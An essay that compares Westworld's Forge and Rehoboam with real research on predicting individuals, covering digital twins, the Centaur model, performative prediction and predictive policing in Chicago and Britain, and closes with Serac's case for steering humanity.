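The best-known test of how well data can predict a person's life is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The organisers used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. They gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables per family, collected up to the child's ninth year, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams were given these outcomes for some families and had to predict them for the rest.

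The organisers scored the forecasts by how much they improved on guessing the average for everyone, where 0 meant no improvement and 1 meant a perfect forecast. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the scale uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller, and 0.05 means it was less than 3% smaller. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the most elaborate machine learning.

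The methods are old now, and Delos has far richer records than a survey, which would help somewhat. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and found that important things in their lives had never entered the data. A hat scanner might have picked up some of these, such as the help of a particular adult. But a record that ends at age nine cannot contain what happens at twelve, and whether a parent loses a job depends partly on an employer nobody has scanned. The Forge avoids this difficulty by replaying scenes in which everything except the guest is already known.

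### Simulating real people

Surveys and experiments come closer to the Forge's method, because the researchers also choose the situation. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered a long social survey as that person. It matched about 69% of the person's answers. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their own answers, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were.

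Much of that accuracy doesn't depend on knowing the individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, breaks down the results of the same project. Agents built from interviews alone scored 0.83, while agents given only facts such as age and sex scored 0.74. The interview-based agents did worse in economic games, where players decide how to share money or whether to trust one another, with a relative score of 0.66.

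The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, roughly a tenth of the length of James's book, but that doesn't mean the people were simpler than James. The language model that processed the transcripts has billions of parameters, and it supplied the grammar, the common sense and most of the typical American's opinions. The Forge likewise has a simulated world to run James in. His 10,247 lines may describe only how he differs from other people, with most of what makes him human stored elsewhere in the machine.

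Researchers now call such simulations "digital twins". Twin-2K-500, one of the largest public datasets for building them, covers 2,058 Americans who answered hundreds of questions on personality, reasoning and economic choices. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, twins built from these answers gave the right answer about 72% of the time, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

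*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports much weaker results. It compared twins with the people they stood for in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, and found the twins only marginally better than generic AI personas. The average correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match in who scores high and who scores low. It also reports that the interview data behind the 85% figure aren't public, so outsiders can't examine them properly.

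High accuracy and a low correlation can easily go together. If 90 out of 100 people answer yes to a question, a program that predicts yes for everyone is right 90% of the time without using any information about them. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the program's relative accuracy is 100%. So when a company advertises the accuracy of its twins, it helps to ask how much better they do than a program that predicts the same answer for everyone.

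Two studies from 2026 found limits in how well models capture individuals. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from the backgrounds and earlier answers of people in a long-running Dutch panel, then compared the personas' answers with the same people's later ones. The personas brought the overall spread of answers closer to the real one, especially on stable matters such as values. But they were of limited use for predicting individuals, and they failed to reproduce how one person's answers to different questions relate to each other. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models fill in personality questionnaires based on things people had written, and concluded that a low average error isn't evidence that a model has captured an individual. Many models stayed close to the typical person.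 GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

Choices in psychological experiments are the closest comparison to James's decisions in the park. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), published in *Nature*, Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. For people whose choices were not in the training data, Centaur predicted the next choice better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task.

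Critics doubt that Centaur thinks the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues got it to recall 256 digits, while a person can recall about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding replaced the instructions for a task with an order to give one particular answer, but the model often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the data that didn't depend on understanding the task.

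These objections concern explanation more than prediction, and the Forge only needs to predict. But a model that relies on patterns in familiar tasks may fail without warning in unfamiliar ones, as the 149th James does. Centaur also uses a person's earlier choices in the same experiment to predict the next one, which is much easier than predicting what the person will do next year.

Real-world evidence supports a modest version of the claim that people are predictable. Computers can predict how a large group will answer questions, and they do fairly well at predicting an individual's stable opinions and repeated choices in a fixed task. They are bad at predicting how individuals' answers to new questions will differ, and worse at predicting life events. Better models may improve on this, particularly with more data on each person, but these studies don't support the idea that people can't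 change.

### How the series revises the verdict

A machine delivers the verdict that people are simple code, and the show's makers began to qualify it almost at once. In a scene after the credits of the same finale, an aged William arrives in the ruined Forge in the far future, and a host that looks like Emily tests him for "fidelity". Joy told Hooton that William has to relive the same loop repeatedly to see whether his behaviour will ever deviate, and that "so far he has disappointed". In James's test, by contrast, a deviation meant failure and incineration. Whoever is testing William at least thinks that change is possible.

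In season three, Rehoboam forecasts human lives, and the finale directly contradicts the claim from the Forge that people are simple code. Dolores tells Caleb that the people who built both their worlds assumed humans have no free will. "They were wrong," she says in Flicks' *Westworld episode 8 season 3 recap*, adding that free will is just very hard. Her evidence is that Caleb, while training as a soldier in a Delos park, talked his comrades out of raping the female hosts.

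Caleb acted decently, but that doesn't prove Dolores's point. A program could produce decent acts as easily as cruel ones, and somebody who knew him well might have predicted what he did. The evidence would be better if he had been predicted to join in and had then refused. Time stresses that he has committed both violent and generous acts, and concludes that he chooses. That counts against any simple label such as "violent man", though a longer description could cover both kinds of act.

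Season four provides a better test. The host with Hale's face has spent years making copies of Caleb, which decay as James's did but also leave messages for their successors. Copy 278 follows these messages out of his cell, reaches the roof and sends a radio message to his daughter. According to TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Puts Aaron Paul(s) Through the Wringer in ‘Fidelity’ (RECAP)*, Hale is then standing behind him. She knew he would escape and let him do it, and she says she has waited a long time to learn what he would tell his daughter. Then she breaks his neck, burns the other copies and prints number 279.

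Even after 277 earlier copies of Caleb, Hale can predict his escape but not his message, so she has to let him climb to the roof and say it. Each copy starts with the same mind but gets further than his predecessors because they have left clues in the cell.

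## How Rehoboam turns personal data into an assigned life

Rehoboam has to forecast what people will do next, including the many who could never afford a day at Westworld, while the Forge only has to reproduce what a guest has already done in the park. Employers and governments act on Rehoboam's forecasts, so a bad one can deprive someone of a career.

### From the ruins of Paris to Incite

Britt's *Westworld Season 3 is just a lazier version of Isaac Asimov's Foundation* dates the destruction of Paris to 2025. Serac and his brother Jean Mi survived it as boys. The brothers decided that there was no God and that they would have to build one. According to Serac, Jean Mi was the genius.

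The brothers needed money and data, and Liam Dempsey Sr., the founder of Incite, had both. According to TV Obsessive, he had gathered a large amount of highly sensitive information about the public before privacy laws stopped anyone else from doing so. They offered him a machine that could predict the stock market.

They named their early versions Saul, David and Solomon. Jaworski's *‘Westworld’ pulls back the curtain on one of its most mysterious characters* dates the start of the Solomon build to 17 April 2039, based on a trailer. According to Westworld Wiki, Solomon could work out the previous few decades from historical data. Dempsey was furious because he had paid for predictions of the future.

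TV Obsessive also questions whether this counts as prediction. It does only if the brothers withheld those decades from the data they gave Solomon. The Forge's test of James Delos seems to lack that safeguard.

Dempsey threatened to close the project, so the brothers took $5 million from him without asking, invested it on the machine's advice and turned it into $100 million. That won him over, though it is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks. Someone with no such skill could match the result about 5% of the time by staking the $5 million on a fair gamble that pays either $100 million or nothing, since 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million. A long list of smaller forecasts, written down in advance, would have been a better test.

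Nerd Union's *“Genre” Westworld Season 3 Episode 5* describes the market predictions as ones the brothers "can choose". If that means they could pick an outcome and make it happen, the machine was already steering people in its first successful demonstration.

According to The Ringer's *Who Can Stop Dolores on ‘Westworld’?* (2020), Dempsey got rich from the system for a decade before he asked how it worked. He also took credit for it. His son, Liam Dempsey Jr., tells Dolores that his father sketched the design in a weekend and spent 15 years building it.

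### The working cycle

Dolores tells Caleb that Rehoboam's founders fed it every purchase, job search, doctor's visit, romantic choice, call and text. Caleb's phone shows Incite as its carrier. Zarmsky (2021), in *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium*, mentions a suggestion that Incite gathers data through its role as a carrier, and points out that real American carriers have sold their customers' locations.

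According to Jaworski, Dempsey supplied yottabytes of data. One yottabyte is 10^24 bytes, or 100 terabytes for each of ten billion people. Each person's 100 terabytes is about 60 times the space needed for all four million guests' books in the Forge, if they are as short as James's.

Refusing to share data wouldn't keep anyone out of Rehoboam's files. When Dolores has the files released, a man on the subway learns that his colleagues find him "loud" and "flaky". Incite presumably got that information from the colleagues.

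The system uses these records to build a model of each person, and it combines the models into what Dolores calls a "mirror world". It can then simulate society's future and look for trouble. Graphics between scenes carry labels such as "divergences" and "anomalies", which Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* interprets as the machine's reports to itself. The forecasts change quickly. While hired criminals are hunting Caleb, the host double of Martin Connells, Incite's head of security, reports that the system has sharply lowered its estimate of Caleb's life expectancy.

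Next, the system chooses a course. According to Refinery29's *What We Learned About The Rehoboam Machine In The Westworld Premiere*, Liam says that Incite lost track of how many thoughts the machine has per second, then corrects "thoughts" to "strategies". Strategy goes beyond forecasting because it involves comparing several possible futures and picking one.

Liam and Serac give different accounts of what Rehoboam should choose for people. Liam says his father saw unrealised potential as the world's biggest problem and wanted to chart a course for every person. Serac wants to prevent collapse. These aims can conflict for someone like Caleb. A system meant to develop his potential would look for work that suited him, but one meant only to keep society stable could leave him on a building site for life, provided he caused no trouble.

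Finally, people and institutions carry out the plan. Caleb tells his friend Francis that they call it a meritocracy, in which the system picks the right people for the right jobs. Files also cover marriage and children, and Dolores talks about whom "they" will invest in. Serac also uses the system's information on heads of state, threatening to bring down the president of Brazil and saying he will be talking to the replacement within six weeks. The cycle repeats as what people do next becomes new data.

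Nobody has to give Caleb an order for any of this to happen. Suppose ten employers judge applicants independently, and each wrongly rejects half of the good ones. A good applicant who tries all ten has a 0.5^10 chance, or about 0.1%, of being rejected by all of them. If all ten rely on the same score, and the score is wrong about half of the good applicants, the chance is 50%. Westworld Wiki describes every company as needing Rehoboam's help, so Caleb can't get around a mistake by applying somewhere else.

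### Caleb's file

Much of Rehoboam's data on Caleb is sad but ordinary. When he was a boy, his mother had her first schizophrenic episode in a diner and left him there. He later fought in a war, has a history of depression, is unmarried, and often goes to a particular pier.

Dolores takes Caleb to the pier and tells him what Rehoboam predicts from his data. According to SlashFilm's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3*, the prediction is that he will kill himself in 10 to 12 years. Caleb scoffs, then admits to himself that he has had such thoughts. His admission suggests that Rehoboam is right about his current state of mind, which is much easier to get right than what he will do a decade later.

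The forecast explains his working life. According to TV Tropes, the system has marked him as fit only for manual labour, and he is rejected for every office job he applies for. Dolores says he will never be more than "a construction worker or a petty criminal", and that by refusing to invest in him, they help cause the death they predict.

The file also counts against marriage and children, but it's hard to tell whether this amounts to a ban or only a warning to possible partners. Doux Reviews describes Caleb as effectively closed off from having a wife or children. Jaworski writes that the released files cover whether people are "allowed to marry or procreate". The series never shows Caleb trying to marry while Rehoboam is running. He has a daughter by season four, after Rehoboam is deleted.

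Caleb tops up his wages through Rico, a gig-work app that pays people to commit crimes. TV Tropes says that Rehoboam uses Rico to channel troublesome people into crime. This is an inference, though it would fit Dolores's remark about petty criminals. Doux Reviews, covering the same episodes, only asks whether Rehoboam controls the app. Whoever runs it, Caleb has been choosing among the crimes it offers, and he has a rule against taking "personals", the jobs that involve hurting people.

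Zarmsky objects that such systems judge people by the groups they belong to and by correlations, leaving out individual choice. This is a fair objection to the use of Caleb's mother's illness and his military service, but less fair to the rest of his file, which draws on his own messages and habits. Still, even a complete record of Caleb contains no years in which he had a good job, so Rehoboam has to estimate from other people how he would have coped with one.

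### Outliers, and a woman with no history

Serac admits that in every projection the world still collapsed because of people "you couldn't predict or control", whom the series calls outliers. His brother, Jean Mi, is one of them, and Serac discovers that Jean Mi has been using the system to run scenarios for murdering Dempsey. Serac says that Rehoboam used to send outliers to war, where they would die or come back unable to cause trouble. He later has them locked up and tries to change them.

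Serac's description of outliers confuses being hard to predict with being hard to control. CBR explains that Rehoboam can't control outliers because it can't predict what they will do next. But a person can be easy to predict and still hard to control, like a campaigner who turns up at every protest whatever the police do. Other people are hard to predict but harmless. If Serac is right that his brother, Jean Mi, was planning a murder, then Jean Mi had become fairly predictable, and Serac's objection was to what he was predicted to do.

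Caleb makes the outlier category even more confusing. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Recap* explains that he is an outlier whom Serac had reconditioned and then used to catch others. Yet Rehoboam has a confident forecast of how his life will end. This may be because the long-run outcome can be easier to forecast than the route, as with the logistic map. Or the forecast may describe Caleb after reconditioning had made him more predictable. The writers may also have wanted him to be both doomed and unpredictable.

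Serac accepts that everyone is somewhat unpredictable. He speaks of "little white spaces", rare moments when chance gives a person real freedom, and he uses one to kill Dempsey and pass the death off as a plane crash. If such moments exist, Rehoboam can be wrong even about people who aren't outliers.

Rehoboam has no data from which to build a model of Dolores, because she has no childhood, medical records or old purchases outside the park. When Liam looks at her through glasses that display people's files, he finds nothing. Even so, Rehoboam detects a threat to its systems early in the season, and Serac works out that she is the cause.

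Dolores's copies are harder to spot than she is, because they take over the lives of people who have files. Connells and Charlotte Hale both have long histories, but these describe the people the hosts replaced. Serac at first believes that Hale is still his informant inside Delos. A user who finds no file can at least tell that something is odd, while a host with Hale's file looks normal until she does something the real Hale wouldn't have done.

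### How far it predicts and how far it commands

Dolores's copy of Connells makes the strongest claim about Rehoboam's power. He tells Bernard that its owners use it to see the future and make it, and that they tell people "what to do, where to live, who to love". He is trying to justify what he is about to do to the system, so he has a reason to exaggerate. Lisa Joy was more careful in an interview quoted by Cheat Sheet, where she said that the humans live on small loops, with narratives that "maybe they aren't fully in charge of".

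Caleb's story mostly supports Joy. The system can keep him out of an office job, but nothing in his file makes him go back to help a wounded stranger. CBR goes too far the other way by claiming that when a life is set to end in suicide, the machine works "to ensure that outcome". Dolores accuses its owners of making Caleb's death more likely by refusing to help him, not of wanting him dead.

It is also unclear how much the public knows. Zarmsky infers from the riots that people had no idea anyone was using their data. But Caleb already knows that a system allocates jobs, and his first reaction to Dolores's revelations is roughly that everyone knows about the data. He is shocked by the forecast and by what others have done because of it. The people on the subway may likewise have tolerated the data collection for years without seeing a result.

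### Brunner's computer and Asimov's crowds

Jonathan Nolan called the name Rehoboam a homage to *Stand on Zanzibar*, John Brunner's 1968 novel about an overcrowded future, in which a corporation owns an AI called Shalmaneser. He said the name had "actually nothing to do with the biblical reference", although the Bible has a King Rehoboam, who ruled after Saul, David and Solomon. That king treated the northern tribes so harshly that they rebelled, leaving him with a much smaller kingdom.

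Selcke (2020), in *Westworld: Why is Incite's supercomputer called 'Rehoboam'?*, doesn't quite believe Nolan, because the four names match too closely. He suggests the series took the habit of naming computers after ancient kings from Brunner, whose Shalmaneser shares its name with a king of Assyria. That seems right, and it is compatible with Nolan's account of where the idea started.

Nolan also took the machine's location from Brunner. Rehoboam, like Shalmaneser, stands in its owner's lobby. Nolan called this good public relations, because schoolchildren can walk around the machine and see there is nothing to fear, while only a handful of people might understand what it is doing. The season doesn't end well for Rehoboam, but when Nolan was asked whether the novel hinted at the ending, he said that things go badly for most people in the book and all right for Shalmaneser.

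Britt compares Rehoboam unfavourably with psychohistory, the science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories. Its inventor, Hari Seldon, forecasts the fall of a galactic empire and plans to shorten the coming dark age from 30,000 years to about 1,000. Britt lists three conditions for psychohistory to work: the population must number in the billions, the forecasts must cover about three generations, and the people must not know about the science. Unlike Seldon, Serac tries to chart individual lives, with less than 30 years of work behind him and his machine on public display.

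The difference in scale matters because individual surprises largely cancel out in a crowd. Suppose a million people have files like Caleb's, and each has a 20% chance of suicide within twelve years, a deliberately high figure. If their fates are independent, the expected number of deaths is 200,000, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 400.

A forecaster could be about 95% confident that the total would fall within 800 of 200,000, an error of less than half a percent. The same forecaster would know only that Caleb's chance was one in five. Employers who turned away the whole million would be rejecting 800,000 people who were not going to kill themselves. Rehoboam could therefore forecast society very accurately while most of its bleak predictions about individuals were wrong, so its success with markets and governments is no evidence that it is right about Caleb.

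More data on each person would help separate people at high risk from those at low risk. Britt complains that Asimov's scientists have far more data and attempt less with it, but their data covers more people, not necessarily in more detail. Incite's files probably hold more about each person, though like the survey data in the Fragile Families Challenge, they can't include later events, such as Caleb finding a wounded woman in a tunnel.

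Asimov's rule about secrecy has a statistical basis too. Errors in predicting individuals cancel out only if they don't all go in the same direction. If the fates of any two people in the example had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would rise from 400 to about 40,000. A public forecast can create such a correlation because everyone reacts to the same news. Dolores creates a much stronger one by sending everybody their files on the same day.

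Forecasts of crowds can also fail because of a single person. In Asimov's *Foundation and Empire*, a mutant called the Mule, who can control people's emotions, wrecks Seldon's forecasts. Serac, who saw a city destroyed, fears such a person. "Somewhere in this group is an agitator who will destroy the world," he tells Dempsey. Averages over billions of people would not reveal that agitator, so Serac has to forecast individuals, even though they are much harder to forecast than crowds.

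## When a forecast helps to make itself true

Rehoboam predicts that Caleb will kill himself within 12 years, and employers reject him because of this forecast. If he did kill himself in that time, it wouldn't show that he would have done so anyway. MEAWW's *'Westworld' Season 3 Episode 3* calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the forecast raises his risk at all, its record of success becomes misleading.

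Computer scientists call a forecast performative if people act on it in ways that change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If enough drivers hear a forecast of a traffic jam and take another road, the jam may never form.

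### How retraining settles on a forecast

Machine learning usually treats the world as fixed. Engineers fit a model to data from some distribution D, and the model's settings, written θ (theta), have no effect on D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution of people and outcomes that results once institutions act on the model. When the model starts to go wrong, engineers commonly retrain it on newer data:

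new θ = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(old θ).

The new model then changes people's lives too. If retraining produces the same θ, Perdomo and colleagues call that θ a performatively stable point.

A simplified version of Caleb's case shows where this can lead. Let θ be the forecast risk of suicide for a large group of people with files like his. If nobody interferes, 10% of them die. Employers who see the forecast turn these people away, and the lost work adds half the forecast to their risk:

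risk = 0.10 + 0.5θ.

Rehoboam first forecasts a risk of 0.10, which is correct for people nobody has interfered with. Employers act on the forecast and the risk rises to 0.15, so retraining raises the forecast to 0.15. That raises the risk to 0.175, and further rounds of retraining raise it to 0.1875 and then towards 0.20, where it levels off because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

Now suppose the same forecast brings help that lowers the risk by half the forecast.

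| | Employers turn people away | Services offer help |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.10 + 0.5θ | 0.10 − 0.5θ |
| Successive forecasts | 0.10, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 … | 0.10, 0.05, 0.075, 0.0625 … |
| Final forecast | 0.20 | about 0.067 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 200 | about 67 |
| Deaths per 1,000 with no forecast | 100 | 100 |

Both forecasts end up accurate, so an auditor who checked them against the death records would find no error in either, even though one doubles the number of deaths and the other cuts it by a third. The auditor could tell them apart only with a similar group of people, whose forecasts nobody had seen, for comparison. Rehoboam covers almost everyone, and the series never shows Serac keeping such a group.

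The forecasts settle because their effect is fairly weak. Raising θ by 0.10 changes the risk by only 0.05, so each correction is half the size of the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable point if D(θ) responds weakly enough to changes in θ and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If the response is too strong, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise. This could describe a rescue service that saves everyone a model forecasts will die. The first model forecasts that everyone will die, so the service saves them all. The next model is trained on those survivors and forecasts no deaths, so the service rescues no one and everyone dies. With further retraining, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

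The first forecast can also affect where later forecasts settle, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research. Suppose employers reject everyone whose forecast risk is 15% or higher, and rejection raises a person's actual risk from 10% to 20%. If the first model puts a group at 12%, retraining lowers the forecast to 10%, where it stays. If it puts an identical group at 16%, retraining raises the forecast to 20%, where it stays. Further data will confirm both figures, and the second group will never find out that its higher risk resulted from an unlucky first score.

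### The stable forecast and the best one

Perdomo and colleagues define the best forecast as the one with the lowest average error once its own effects are included. Retraining doesn't necessarily find it. If a death counts as 1 and a survival as 0, the stable forecast of 0.20 has an average squared error of 0.16. If Rehoboam instead forecast zero for everyone, employers would turn nobody away, 10% of the group would die, and the average squared error would be 0.10. The zero forecast is plainly wrong, but its average error is lower because fewer people die. Retraining misses it because each round fits the forecast to the latest deaths without accounting for the forecast's effect on them.

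Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, the stable forecast is close to the best one when forecasts have little effect. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows how far apart the two can be in other cases, including an example in which retraining leads to the forecast with the highest error.

The best forecast in this sense isn't necessarily good for people. In the suicide example, the forecast with the lowest error also causes the fewest deaths, but only because a low risk is easier to predict than a moderate one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. The lowest-error forecast makes the coin more biased than the stable forecast does, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. If Serac judged Rehoboam by accuracy alone, he would reward it for making people's lives predictable, whether or not those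 lives were good.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A forecasting model can do hidden harm even if nobody retrains it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model uses the tumour's growth rate and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited most.

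The hospital might not notice the harm, as an invented example shows. In this example, half the tumours grow slowly and half grow fast. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60% in the slow group but falls to 20% in the fast group. Hospitals often judge such models by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The model appears to improve, with its AUC rising from 0.60 to 0.71, because half of the fast-group patients who would have survived for six months with radiotherapy now die sooner.

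For the same reason, a helpful model can look as if it is failing. If doctors give effective drugs to patients whose forecast risk of a heart attack is high, those patients may have no more heart attacks than anyone else. The AUC then falls, and a hospital that monitors only the AUC might withdraw a model that saves lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also examine calibration. If a model is well calibrated, 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk will have the outcome. They prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has made no useful difference, because either nobody's treatment changed or the change had no effect. In the suicide example, the original forecast of 10% was calibrated until employers used it, and then 15% of the group died. That mismatch was the evidence that the forecast was affecting people, and retraining the model removes it.

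The proofs cover simple cases in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested the idea with simulations but not with patients' records, so they show how such harm could stay hidden but don't measure how common it is. They recommend giving the model to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients with those of other caregivers. In the suicide example, a trial like this would find that 20% of patients died in one group and 10% in the other.

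Without a trial, doctors may be unable to learn that a forecast is out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients a machine that adds oxygen to the blood if their forecast chance of survival is below 10%. The machines might improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital's data would not show it because none of these patients would receive the treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, or learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. The equivalent for Rehoboam would be studying people who got good jobs despite their files, though it may have prevented all such cases.

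### Chicago's list of people at risk

Police in Chicago scored named individuals, much as Rehoboam does. For a pilot in 2013, the department used a statistical model of who had been arrested with whom to list the 426 people it thought most at risk of involvement in gun violence. It sent this Strategic Subjects List to district commanders and left them to decide what to do.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. The list had no apparent effect on the city's homicide figures, and people on it were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. However, they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

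The model was supposed to predict who would be the victim or offender in a shooting. If the police count an arrest as proof that someone was an offender, using the list to choose suspects will make the list look more accurate, even if it doesn't change who fires a gun. But some of the arrests may have been correct. The researchers also could not assign people to the list at random, so unmeasured differences between the two groups may explain part of the result.

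Later versions of the model covered far more people. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. Anyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, even for a minor non-violent offence, but a gunshot victim who had never been arrested did not. Several inputs were arrests, whether or not they led to a conviction. From 2015, officers included the scores in arrest reports. A score could also contribute to an official warning, and anyone who had been warned could face harsher charges if arrested again.

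Chicago therefore had the conditions for a feedback loop, in which arrests raise scores and higher scores attract police attention that leads to more arrests. Nobody measured whether this happened. It could not have happened in full for nearly two and a half years, because the department did not update the scores during that time. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

The inspector general also found that a commander had badly misunderstood who was on the list. The commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police had confirmed only 16.3% as members. The harm a forecast does depends on what people think it means, which may be much worse than what the model predicts.

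### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a more benign forecast. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated the dropout risk of every pupil in grades six to nine, using more than 40 pieces of information about each. The department hoped that schools would step in early, but it did not tell them how to respond to a score and did not systematically record what they did.

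Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe evaluated nearly a decade of the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The scores ranked pupils accurately by risk. They may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out zero effect. Information about schools and districts would have directed help about as efficiently as the individual scores, because so much of a pupil's risk depended on their school. If so, the state could have focused on the schools with the most dropouts without labeling any child.

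In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan object more broadly to "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They identify seven recurring flaws, including that good predictions don't guarantee good decisions, that the measured outcome often differs from the one people care about, and that those affected can rarely contest the decisions. They argue that these flaws undermine the legitimacy of such systems by default, so developers should have to justify using them.

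Caleb's treatment has all three of these flaws. A forecast of his death may be useful to a doctor, but an employer needs to know whether he can do the job. He also can't appeal against a file he has never seen. Employers without forecasts also make unfair and unaccountable decisions, but they make different mistakes from one another, so an applicant whom one employer misjudges can try the next.

### When forecasts help people

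Forecasts can still direct scarce help to the people who need it. According to *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), experimental evidence suggests that early warning systems in schools can reduce chronic absence and course failure. In policing, Mohler et al. (2015) report field trials in which patrols that followed a computer's forecasts of crime locations reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Patrols that followed human analysts' forecasts had no significant effect. Saunders and colleagues point out that developers of the software co-authored that study, and that another experiment with location forecasts found no reduction in property crime.

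A forecast helps only if there is something useful to do about it. A school can ring the parents of a child who stops turning up, but Chicago's commanders received names without a plan that anyone had shown to work. The people in charge also need to know who would benefit from help, and the radiotherapy example shows that these aren't always the people at highest risk. Forecasting the effect of help requires experiments or very good records of who received it in the past.

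The effect also depends on who else sees the score. Suppose a clinic and employers both receive Caleb's forecast. The clinic's help lowers his risk by 0.2θ, but rejection by employers still adds 0.5θ, so his risk is 0.10 + 0.3θ. The forecast settles at about 0.14. Although the clinic's help works, he would be safer if nobody had made the forecast. In Chicago, the social services programme and the programme for prosecuting repeat offenders could both use the same scores, and every officer could look them up.

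### Forecasting crime in Britain

British officials have been studying whether they can predict who will commit murder. The project began in January 2023, and Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people for it, according to *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* by the civil liberties group Statewatch. The group objects that the data include records of mental health, addiction and self-harm, and that biased policing has shaped the records.

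The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to questions about the project, describes it as research on people who already had a conviction and a full risk assessment, and says that the results will not affect anyone's path through the justice system. If so, the forecasts can't make themselves true, because D(θ) stays the same whatever the model predicts. But Statewatch found a reference to "future operationalisation" in the project's documents. If probation officers supervised people more strictly because of a score, they would probably catch more breaches of the rules. The ministry would then need a comparison group to tell whether those people were dangerous or only watched more closely.

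The government also plans a map that predicts where crime will occur in England and Wales. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reports that the map has £4 million in funding and should be in use by 2030. Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, has suggested using predictive policing to identify the 1,000 most dangerous men. Being on such a list could affect how police treat a man every time they encounter him, whereas the map would mostly change where officers patrol.

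The Ministry of Justice is also considering forecasts about children, and in early 2026 it set up a panel to advise on them. Under the panel's terms of reference, *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026), any model must serve the child's long-term interests and minimise stigma. A justice minister chairs the panel, which cannot block a project.

The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026), an account of a panel's first meeting, opens with the statistic that 80% of prolific adult offenders received their first caution or conviction as children. A forecaster would instead need to know how many children who are cautioned or convicted become prolific offenders. Panel members pointed out that children change quickly between 11 and 15, so earlier trends may not continue, and that treating a child as a "risk" can itself push the child towards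 crime. Some also warned that a model might identify concerns about a child when no service has the capacity to act on them, leaving the child with the label but without the help that was supposed to justify it.

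## Serac's case for steering humanity, and the objections

Britain's youth justice panel worries about the harm a label might do to a child. Engerraund Serac accepts far greater harms because he believes that humanity will otherwise die out. He never sets out his whole argument in one place, but it has four steps:

1. Without steering, civilisation will end within decades.
2. Steering prevents this.
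3. No gentler means would prevent it.
4. Therefore it is right to steer.

The fourth step follows only if survival is worth what steering costs, which Serac takes for granted.

Serac bases the first step partly on history. As a boy he saw the ruins of Paris, and he tells Maeve that humanity had always stumbled from one catastrophe to the next. Smail, in *The Mystery Of 'Westworld' Villain Serac*, quotes his boast about Rehoboam: "For the first time, history had an author."

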